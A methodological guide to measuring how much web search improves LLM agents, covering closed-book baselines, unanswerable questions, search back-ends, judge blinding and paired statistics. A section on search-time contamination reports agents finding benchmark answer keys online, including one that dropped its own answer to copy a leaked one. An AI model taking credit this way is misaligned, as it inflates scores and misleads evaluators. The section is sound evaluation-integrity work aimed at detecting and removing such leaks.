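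A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that search added less. MiniMax fell from 60.4% to 28.0%, the lowest score of all. But since it could recall under 2% of the answers, tools must have added at least 26 points, not far below the 28.5 they added on BrowseComp (although the BrowseComp gain uses pass@4). Its score probably fell mostly because it could recall fewer answers.

The rankings changed too, though less than *LiveBrowseComp* suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The top three on BrowseComp stayed the top three, in a slightly different order. A static benchmark is therefore still a fair guide to which agents are best overall, but it doesn't reliably show how much of their success comes from searching.

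Recent questions have two practical weaknesses. A model released a few months later may have learned the answers in training, so evaluators have to repeat the closed-book run for each new model. The reference answers also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the answers in their benchmarks by hand, 76% of the errors they found were facts that had changed since the answer was written. An agent that finds the new answer is then marked wrong, while a model without search that recalls the old one is marked right, so the comparison understates what search adds.

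Walters and colleagues reduced this problem by recording both the old and the new value of every fact, so they could tell an outdated answer from any other mistake. For example, a model that named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in August 2026 was five months out of date. They also included facts that had not changed, which shows whether search changes answers that should stay the same.

### Questions with no answer

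Some questions have no right answer, and the best response is to explain why or ask what the user means. Researchers call this abstention. A test with only answerable questions can't detect whether search makes a model worse at abstaining.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart of similar length and topic, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

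Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. (Xie and colleagues describe these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting scores.) On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, search raises the overall score by about 3 points. If two thirds of the questions were unanswerable, search would slightly lower the overall score.

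The average exaggerates the harm for most of the models. Hermes3-3B, a small open model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% on abstention. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than that 2.5-point loss. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that they could decline to answer, correct abstention rose by 10 points with search still on, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

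Search can discourage abstention partly because people seldom write web pages about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained signs that the question had no answer. Models abstained correctly about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents contained such signs, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. The documents may not account for the whole difference, because questions that retrieve the first kind may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable.

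### Sort the questions before the comparison

The following procedure keeps these groups apart:

1. Collect questions that resemble those the agent will receive, and estimate how common each kind is. A sample of real user questions is best for a product decision.
2. Check every reference answer shortly before the test, and record when each fact last changed. Remove questions that make no sense on their own. Some of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions referred to "the article" without naming it, so even a perfect search could not have answered them.
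3. Mark the unanswerable questions by hand. Score them by whether the model abstains, and allow abstention in both conditions.
4. Run the rest closed-book, about four times each, with the prompt that the search-off condition will use.
5. Label a question "remembered" if the model is right in most of those runs. Label it "recent" if the model is not, and the fact changed after its training cut-off. Put older facts that the model doesn't know in a group of their own, since Kale's results suggest that it can be large.
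6. Run both conditions on every question, with fresh search-off runs. Don't reuse the runs that sorted the questions.
7. Report the number of questions, both scores and the effect for each group. Then combine the effects using the shares from step 1.

Step 6 matters because some questions get labeled "remembered" only because the model guessed correctly. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions and is right half the time. After a single closed-book run, about 50 of them would be labeled "remembered", with a score of 100%. On a second run, the model would get only about 25 of those 50 right. If the first run also served as the search-off score, a search tool that did nothing would seem to lower accuracy on these questions by 50 points. Sorting on several runs makes the labels more reliable, and scoring on fresh runs removes the rest of this bias.

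A finished report might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Group | Questions tested | Share of real traffic | Search off | Search on | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembered | 200 | 70% | 98% | 97% | −1 |
| Older, not remembered | 200 | 15% | 10% | 60% | +50 |
| Recent | 200 | 10% | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| Unanswerable | 200 | 5% | 55% | 47% | −8 |
| Weighted by traffic | 800 | 100% | 74.9% | 87.3% | +12.4 |

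Testing the same number of questions from each group gives a reasonably precise estimate for every group, including any that are rare in practice. But a simple average over the 800 questions would show a gain of 25 points, about twice what these users would get.

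## Control what the search tool can return

Live search results vary with the date, the user's location, the provider and the provider's current ranking of pages, even when the questions stay the same. Only the search-on condition receives these results, so a change in them can change the measured effect of search. Suppose an agent scores 50% without search and 70% with it in March, then 50% and 62% in June. The measured effect has dropped from 20 percentage points to 12, but the model could be the same. The drop could have happened because a news site put its articles behind a paywall or the search engine changed its ranking.

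Changing the source of the search results can shift scores by several points. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a small model on six benchmarks using stored documents, then repeated the tests with a live search service. With live search, the score stayed the same on one benchmark and fell by 1.4 to 8.2 points on the other five, probably because the stored documents were more relevant. The paper calls the two sets of results consistent, since the model did well on the same benchmarks both times. But a change of 8 points could be half the effect that an ablation measures.

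### Live, cached, fixed and replayed search

| Set-up | What the agent searches | What repeats exactly | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live search | The current web | Nothing | No realism, but nobody can rerun the test exactly |
| Cached pages | Stored copies of web pages, ranked by a live engine | The text of each page | Pages that nobody stored |
| Fixed collection | A closed set of documents with its own search engine | Pages and ranking | The size and clutter of the web, and the commercial engine |
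| Replay | Recorded results of earlier calls | The result of any recorded call | Results for new queries |

Live search is the right choice for a company deciding whether to switch search on, because its users will get live results. Repeating the search-on runs on several days shows how much the score varies, and saving every search result lets the experimenter investigate later.

A cache keeps the pages from changing. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, built one called RetroSearch, which handles a query as follows:

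1. It sends the query to Google through a live search service.
2. It looks up each result in a database of stored pages and in other archives.
3. It drops any result without a stored copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the stored text.
5. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format.

Agents scored about as well with RetroSearch as on the live web, but all the runs took place within two months, so the stored pages had little time to go out of date. Google's live ranking can also reveal later events. If an obscure company becomes famous after the pages were stored, Google may rank its old pages higher, and Bosse and colleagues did nothing to prevent this.

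*WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) reuses the recorded result when a query exactly matches an earlier one and sends any other query to the live search engine. This setup was built for training, where it saves time, but in an ablation it would give some questions old results and others new ones.

With a fixed collection, the experimenter controls the ranking as well as the pages. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers free search over two large public collections of web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. It reports that research systems perform about as well with this search as with commercial search services.

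But the choice of collection can favor the search condition. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored research reports by how much of a topic they covered. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 with its provider's web search and 47.94 with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The scoring criteria were built from Wikipedia, which gave an advantage to the agent that could read only Wikipedia. The two setups also used different research workflows. The 11-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Wikipedia is a better source than the web.

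Replaying recorded results gives the most exact repetition, but agents rarely write the same query twice. Two systems built for more than search handle unrecorded calls differently. *Firefly* (2026) returns an error if a call resembles nothing in its records. If the call differs only slightly from a recorded one, a language model adapts the recorded result. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a language model invents a plausible response from the eight most similar recorded calls, and the system logs the call so that someone can run it for real later.

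Neither method suits a factual ablation very well. Errors penalize a model for writing different queries from the model that made the recordings, and made-up results may contain false facts. Replay works best in the passive control, where the model reads saved results and writes no queries.

### Why a date filter is not a snapshot

A live search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date can still return later information. Researchers often use this restriction when they test forecasting on events that have already happened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions and roughly 100 pages per question. At least one page revealed major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A page directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55% of the questions,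 respectively.

Some pages had changed since they were published. For a question asked in 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but its "related articles" section mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages showed the wrong date for their last update.

These leaks can make search appear to help when it doesn't. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events with different sets of documents. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with documents that contained major leaks. An experimenter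 who compared only the first and last scores would conclude that search greatly improves the model's forecasts, although the documents without leaks barely helped.

That gain is exaggerated, because all 93 questions had a page that leaked the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally appear with them. But a smaller leak would still bias the comparison in the same direction.

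### BrowseComp-Plus

To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, the fixed collection behind the evidence-blocked search described earlier, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Human annotators then checked the pages and searched for any that were missing. Only 830 questions remained, because o3 found no evidence for some, the researchers couldn't download the evidence for others, and many failed the human check.

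To make the search harder, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 76 misleading documents and 6.1 with supporting evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

The search tool returns five results per query and shows only the first 512 tokens of each. Since the average document is over 5,000 words long, this removes most of the text. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of questions, at least one of the documents marked as containing the answer has it in the first 512 tokens.

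For the other 13.5%, or about 112 questions, the tool can't show the agent the answer in any of those documents. The agent might still infer the answer from other clues or remember it, but a failure on these questions may be due to the cut. Even the 86.5% is a little too high, because an agent also needs the text that connects the answer to the clues, and the check did not cover that. When the researchers added a tool for reading whole documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B seldom used the new tool, and its accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

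The choice of search engine mattered more. BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares the documents' meanings with the query's.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | +14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | +14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | +20.8 |
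| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | +20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | +9.6 |

All of these scores were measured with search, on the same questions and documents. If GPT-4.1 could answer 5% of the questions from memory (an invented figure), search would add about 10 points with BM25 and 30 with the neural engine. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly when given all the supporting documents directly, so the upper limit is higher still.

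A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding general web pages to bring the total to 9.8 million. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. As they conclude, the larger collection didn't change which engine was better, but the better engine's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, so the size of an effect measured on the small collection may not carry over to the web. The test used only two weak models that searched once or twice per question, and stronger agents might cope better with the extra documents.

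### Different tools with the same name

Commercial search tools also differ enough to count as different treatments. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to find a scientific paper, copy the last sentence of its introduction, count its figures and tables, and copy their captions. In one set of runs, the agents used OpenAI's built-in search, which combines finding and reading pages. In another, they used a custom search tool with one function that returned five snippets with their URLs and another that fetched a full page.

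Switching to the custom search tool raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points and GPT-5's by 5, so the measured effect of search varies with the tool. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons better depends less on its search tool. GPT-5 may also have gained less because it was already close to 90% and had less room to improve.

In *SealQA* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues collected questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, GPT-5 with tools scored only 43.2%, and more reasoning didn't reliably improve the scores of the OpenAI models tested. Such questions test whether an agent can cope with bad results, but they are particularly sensitive to changes in the web, because one clear new article could settle a conflict between older pages and make a hard question easy. LongSeal, part of the benchmark, avoids this by giving the model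 a set of documents, most of them distractors. Models still often failed to identify the relevant ones.

### When the agent finds the answer key

Test questions and their answers are often online, and an agent with search may find them during the test. This is search-time contamination. It can only raise the search-on score, so all of the inflation ends up in the measured effect of search:

Inflation = share of questions affected × gain in accuracy on those questions

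Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for such contamination in three research agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. They checked whether an agent retrieved a copy of the test set from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), about 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2–4% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and switched to it.

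When the researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, contamination from Hugging Face added only about half a point to the overall HLE score (0.034 × 15). Half a point can change the order of two closely matched models, but it can't explain most of the benefit of search, because Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the three agents, scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without.

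Hugging Face is only one possible source of leaked answers. Restricting search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores further, but they stayed well above the scores without search. Some of that drop may come from removing answers on other sites, and some from losing useful new pages. Date filters let later information through, so the restriction probably didn't remove every leak.

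### Three kinds of leak

A copy of the test set among the search results doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separate three kinds of leak:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include the address of a page that appears to host the benchmark or similar exam questions. The researchers detect it by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
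- *Question-context leakage*: a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. They detect it by finding the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgment.

The detector for explicit answers is fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the leaks it flagged on one benchmark and all of them on another, where it caught 83% of the real leaks. The URL patterns are much cruder. They include the words "test" and "question", so they could flag an ordinary medical page about a blood test as a benchmark page.

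Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions, with and without search. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of questions for which the agent found an explicit answer.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gain | Answer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | +14.87 | 24.3% |
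| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | +12.16 | 0.9% |
| HLE (149 biology and chemistry questions) | 15.44% | 24.83% | +9.39 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | +3.02 | 3.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 91.96% | 94.86% | +2.90 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | +2.28 | 2.7% |

MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which many exam-preparation sites reproduce. It has the largest gain, 15 points, but also by far the most leaked answers, so the gain is hard to interpret. The 12-point gain on MedXpertQA is much more convincing evidence that search helps, because the agent almost never found a leaked answer to its questions.

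Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%. That matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.83% and its 20.78% on the questions where no benchmark page appeared. But the agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, so unless the detector missed some, copied answers could have added at most 2 points.

On MedMCQA, the inflation is harder to bound. The agent correctly answered about 481 of the 507 questions with leaked answers. On questions where a benchmark page appeared but no question text or answer leaked, its accuracy was 84%. At that rate it would have answered about 428 correctly, so the leaks would have added 53 correct answers, or 2.5 points. This assumes that the two groups of questions were equally difficult, which is doubtful.

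A high leak rate doesn't always inflate scores much. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer 60% of the time. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added almost nothing.

### Why splitting the runs misleads

Comparing scores on questions where a leak occurred with scores on questions where none did may mislead as a measure of contamination. On MedMCQA, Tongyi scored 86.12% where benchmark pages appeared and 90.24% where they didn't. Taken literally, this would mean that finding benchmark pages lowered the agent's score by about 4 points.

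The more likely reason is that harder questions prompt more searching. Each search is another chance to come across a benchmark page, so the group with leaks contains more of the hard questions. An invented example with 200 questions shows how this can reverse the result. Here a leak always raises accuracy by 10 points:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | 20 questions, 100% right | 60 questions, 60% right | 70% |
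| No leak | 80 questions, 90% right | 40 questions, 50% right | 77% |

Scores are 7 points lower overall on the questions with leaks, although leaks helped in both columns. Comparing these two groups is the same mistake as comparing the prompts a model searched on with those it didn't. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, but their own figures make this hard to believe. The agent scored only 61.74% on MedMCQA questions where it found the question's wording but no answer, and seeing the question again is unlikely to have lowered its score that much.

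The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The agent scored 29.17% on the HLE questions where benchmark pages appeared and 20.78% on those where they didn't, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the pages caused.

A better method is to follow the same question through a run. In the MedMCQA runs, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time one turn later. This increase is strong evidence that the agent uses leaked answers, but it overstates the gain because turns with no provisional answer counted as wrong.

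Rerunning the question with the leak blocked is better still. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the GPQA questions that had leaks, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them fell. Comparing those questions with the rest had suggested that contamination had no effect, because accuracy was no higher on the questions with leaks.

### Block, check, rerun and report

No single safeguard reliably keeps benchmark answers out of search results. Benchmark authors can require users to register before downloading the data, or add a unique marker string that lets developers filter it out. Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies anyway, some with the marker removed. Limiting a search tool to trustworthy sources can also fail. Valyu, a research agent that draws on curated sources, found no answers to 100 MedQA questions but found answers to most of a sample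 from PubMedQA. PubMedQA's questions come from medical abstracts that Valyu can search.

The following steps catch most of the problem:

1. *Make a blocklist before the main run.* Include dataset hosts, the benchmark's own site and paper, and any sites that reproduce its questions. Searching for the exact text of a few questions will turn up some of these. Apply the block in the search tool and leave the prompt alone, since telling the agent about forbidden sites would add another difference between the conditions.
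2. *Check the logs after the run.* Save every query, address, snippet and page. Look for the benchmark's name in the addresses and for long stretches of the question in the text, then check whether the answer appears nearby. A language model can do the last part if a person reviews a sample. Finding a source document is legitimate when the test is meant to measure searching, so decide in advance what counts as a leak.
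3. *Rerun every affected question with the leaking pages blocked.* Include the questions the agent got wrong, because rerunning only the right answers would lower the score by chance alone. Don't simply drop the affected questions, which may be harder than the rest. Check the new logs too, in case the agent found another copy. Rerunning some unaffected questions at the same time shows how much scores change without any leak.
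4. *Report both results.* Suppose an agent gets 80 of 200 questions right without search and 120 with it, and the logs show leaks on 12 questions, of which it got 11 right. In the rerun it gets 6 of those 12 right, so its search-on total falls to 115. The report should give the effect of search as 20 points before the correction and 17.5 after it, along with the blocklist and the number of questions affected.

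## Score the answers and compute the difference

After running both conditions, the experimenter has two answers to every question. The next step is to score each answer and compare the difference between the scores with what chance alone could produce. Scoring needs at least as much care as the statistics, because a judge that favors one condition creates a difference that no significance test can distinguish from an effect of the tool.

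### Hide the condition from the judge

Short factual answers are easy to score fairly. The harness extracts the final answer in the same format in both conditions, and a person or program compares it with the reference. Long answers are harder to score because search leaves traces in them, such as links, source lists, extra length and phrases like "according to recent reports". A judge who sees these traces can tell which condition produced the answer and may reward the traces themselves.

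People seem to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations don't support the claims. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how users choose between answers from models with search, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in the statistical model of users' choices, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Language models used as judges are less predictable. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a higher citation count was associated with a 12.8-point lower chance of being chosen by one judge, Skywork, and a 2.1-point lower chance with another, Llama. An experimenter therefore can't assume which way citations bias the scores and subtract that bias.

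Blinding the judge works better:

1. Remove links, citation markers, source lists and any mention of searching from the answers in both conditions.
2. Shuffle the two conditions together, and don't show the judge tool calls or file names.
3. If the judge compares two answers side by side, run each comparison in both orders.
4. Ask the judge to guess which condition a sample of answers came from. If it guesses right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

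The wording of the judge's instructions can also favor one condition. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, asked their judge whether the reference answer was present in the response. A long response that mentions three candidates could pass without committing to any of them. It is safer to ask whether the response gives the reference answer as its final answer.

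When citations are part of what the experiment measures, the answers need one score for accuracy, with the citations removed, and another for whether each source supports its claim. The judge has to open the sources to give the second score, as the judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) does. In their example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper's criteria require answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

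### Check the judge in each condition

Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

Measured accuracy = *s* × (share right) + *f* × (share wrong)

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *s* of right answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. If both rates are the same with and without the tool, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 9, which is a tolerable error.

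Judging errors do more harm when their rate differs between conditions. Suppose the agent answers half the questions correctly both with and without search, so search adds nothing. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers without search but 15% with search, because the latter sound better researched, the measured gain will be 5 points.

A judge's overall agreement with people can hide this problem. To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from 10 answers, which took about 10 hours. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the cited source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The 87.9% is good, since the two people agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time. But an ablation also needs separate agreement figures for each condition.

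The questions whose verdict changes between conditions are the best ones to check by hand, because they determine the measured gain. Checking a smaller sample of the rest will show whether the judge is missing changes. The checkers also shouldn't know which condition produced each answer.

Agreement figures are also too high if researchers tune the judge on the same answers they use to test it. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with one human expert on 60 tasks and revised the scoring instructions until the two agreed well enough. The final agreement scores were between 0.73 and 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they may not hold for the other tasks.

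### Treat refusals and failed runs alike

A run can end in a right answer, a wrong answer, a refusal or a technical failure. The experimenter should record these separately in both conditions and decide before the test how to score each one.

Dropping unusable answers can badly distort a score. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, the study of numerical estimates described earlier, DeepSeek-Reasoner had a median error of 5.9% at its lowest reasoning setting, by far the best result in the study. But 88.8% of its responses at that setting were unusable, mostly because it used up its token budget on reasoning and returned nothing. At the highest setting it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. The error at the lowest setting was probably low because the questions it did answer were easier.

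Runs with search on can fail in more ways, so the rule for scoring failures affects the measured gain. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each run after 120 seconds and counted failures as wrong. This is reasonable for a product decision, because a user who gets no answer hasn't been helped. To measure the value of retrieved text, it makes more sense to rerun failures under the same rule in both conditions. If a question still has no usable answer in one condition, it should be left out of both, and the report should give the number of questions left out.

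The judge can also fail in just one of the conditions. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. If they had scored those answers, the judge might have marked claims as unsupported only because it couldn't read the sources.

Even when every question has an answer, a report should give the refusal rate next to the error rate, because an agent that declines half the questions may make few errors and still be of little use. Questions without an answer need their own score, as explained earlier.

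### Measure more than one outcome

Liu and colleagues took the description of a new machine-learning method from each of 300 papers and asked seven models to plan experiments to test it. The judge scored six parts of each plan from 0 to 5, for a total of up to 30. Any part with a serious error, such as an invented dataset, an unsuitable metric or a broken constraint, scored zero.

| Model | Total, search off | Total, search on | Serious-error rate, search off | Serious-error rate, search on |
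| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.22 | 16.77 | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.62 | 18.38 | 2.00% | 5.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.65 | 12.66 | 3.33% | 2.67% |
| Grok-4 | 12.55 | 13.12 | 5.33% | 4.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.92 | 13.76 | 7.67% | 14.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.05 | 12.88 | 8.67% | 9.33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.62 | 15.60 | 13.33% | 9.33% |

Search did not raise overall quality. The average total score across the seven models fell from 14.95 to 14.74, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference for five of them.

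DeepSeek's total score barely changed, but the number of its plans with serious errors nearly doubled, from 23 to 42. These errors could hardly have affected the total, because DeepSeek averaged only about 2 points on each of the parts where most of them would occur. Another 19 zeros would therefore lower its average total by only about 0.13 points (19 × 2 ÷ 300). The errors would matter much more than that to someone who has to throw away a plan built on an invented dataset.

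GPT-5.2 made almost no serious errors with or without search, but its total score fell by 1.45 points with search. Its scores for choosing datasets, baselines and metrics rose by 0.52 points altogether, while its score for planning the experiments fell by 1.97. These opposite changes, which can't be seen in the total alone, suggest using search to choose datasets, baselines and metrics but not to plan the experiments.

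*HalluHard* shows how much the result can depend on the subject. Its conversations begin with questions about law, research, medicine or coding, and two follow-up questions come after each. The judge samples up to five claims per answer, so that a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one. For coding, it instead marks a whole answer as wrong if it includes an invented package or function. These are the shares of claims (or coding answers) that the judge found to be unsupported or invented:

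| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, off | GPT-5.2 thinking, on | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search clearly reduced errors in research and medicine. The evidence that it increased errors elsewhere is much weaker. With 600 answers per condition, chance could easily produce Opus's 3.3-point increase in coding or GPT-5.2's 2.1-point increase on legal cases.

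Fan and colleagues also separated two ways a research claim can fail. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of missing or wrong sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its rate of claims that their source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. One likely reason the second rate stayed high is that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

When a test measures several outcomes, one is likely to show a striking change by chance. The experimenter should therefore name one main outcome before the test, and treat surprises in the others as reasons to run another test.

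### The paired difference

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions with search and without it, and the judge marks each answer right or wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Right without search | Wrong without search | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right with search | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| Wrong with search | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 51% to 60%, a gain of 9 points, but a different 200 questions would have given a somewhat different gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error estimates how much the gain would typically vary from one sample to another.

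The calculation starts with the change on each question, *d*, which is the score with search minus the score without it:

1. *d* is +1 on 34 questions, −1 on 16 and 0 on the other 150.
2. The average of *d* is (34 − 16) ÷ 200 = 0.09.
3. The variance of *d* is the sum of (*d* − 0.09)² over all questions, divided by 199. This gives 48.38 ÷ 199 = 0.243.
4. The standard error is √(0.243 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.
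5. The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 2 to 16 points.

If many experimenters repeated this test with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average gain. The same steps work for scores from 0 to 5 or on any other scale.

A common mistake is to treat the two conditions as if they had used different questions. The standard error then combines the uncertainty of the two accuracies:

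√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 200) = 0.049

Without pairing, the interval becomes about −1 to 19 points, so the same data no longer rule out a gain of zero. The unpaired method counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise, even though both conditions used the same questions. Pairing removes that noise. In this example, the scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.51, so pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would. Pairing only requires keeping the score for each question.

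In conversations like those in *HalluHard*, another language model writes the follow-up questions in response to the answers so far, so the two conditions share only the opening question. Later answers therefore shouldn't be paired turn by turn. The right unit to compare is the whole conversation, with one average score per condition.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's test checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It ignores the 150 questions with the same result in both conditions. If search made no difference, each of the other 50 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With *b* for the questions right only with search and *c* for those right only without it:

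χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (|34 − 16| − 1)² ÷ 50 = 5.78

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.016, so if search made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.6% of such tests. An unpaired test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.07. When fewer than about 25 questions change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better.

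The interval is more useful than the p-value for making a decision. A company that would pay for search only if it added at least 5 points can be fairly confident that search helps, but it can't yet tell whether the gain is as large as 5 points.

### Repeated runs

An agent that runs twice on the same question may give two different answers. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes an ablation that measures this effect. The system ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and some of its components run only after the ranking is finished. Removing them can't affect the ranking, but each removal meant running the whole system again, and accuracy over 624 patients shifted by as much as 2.4 points. A reader who ignored the variation between runs would conclude that a component that only writes up the results makes the diagnosis worse.

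In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. For each of the 12 set-ups, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Two runs of the same agent would therefore often differ by 2 points, and occasionally by 4.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. But computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything the agent does afterwards may depend on that choice.

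Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug. In one, the agent continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across all their set-ups, temperature zero made runs diverge later but didn't reliably reduce the variation in scores.

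Lowering the temperature can change the agent being tested. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason. The experimenter should use the temperature that users will get and run each question several times.

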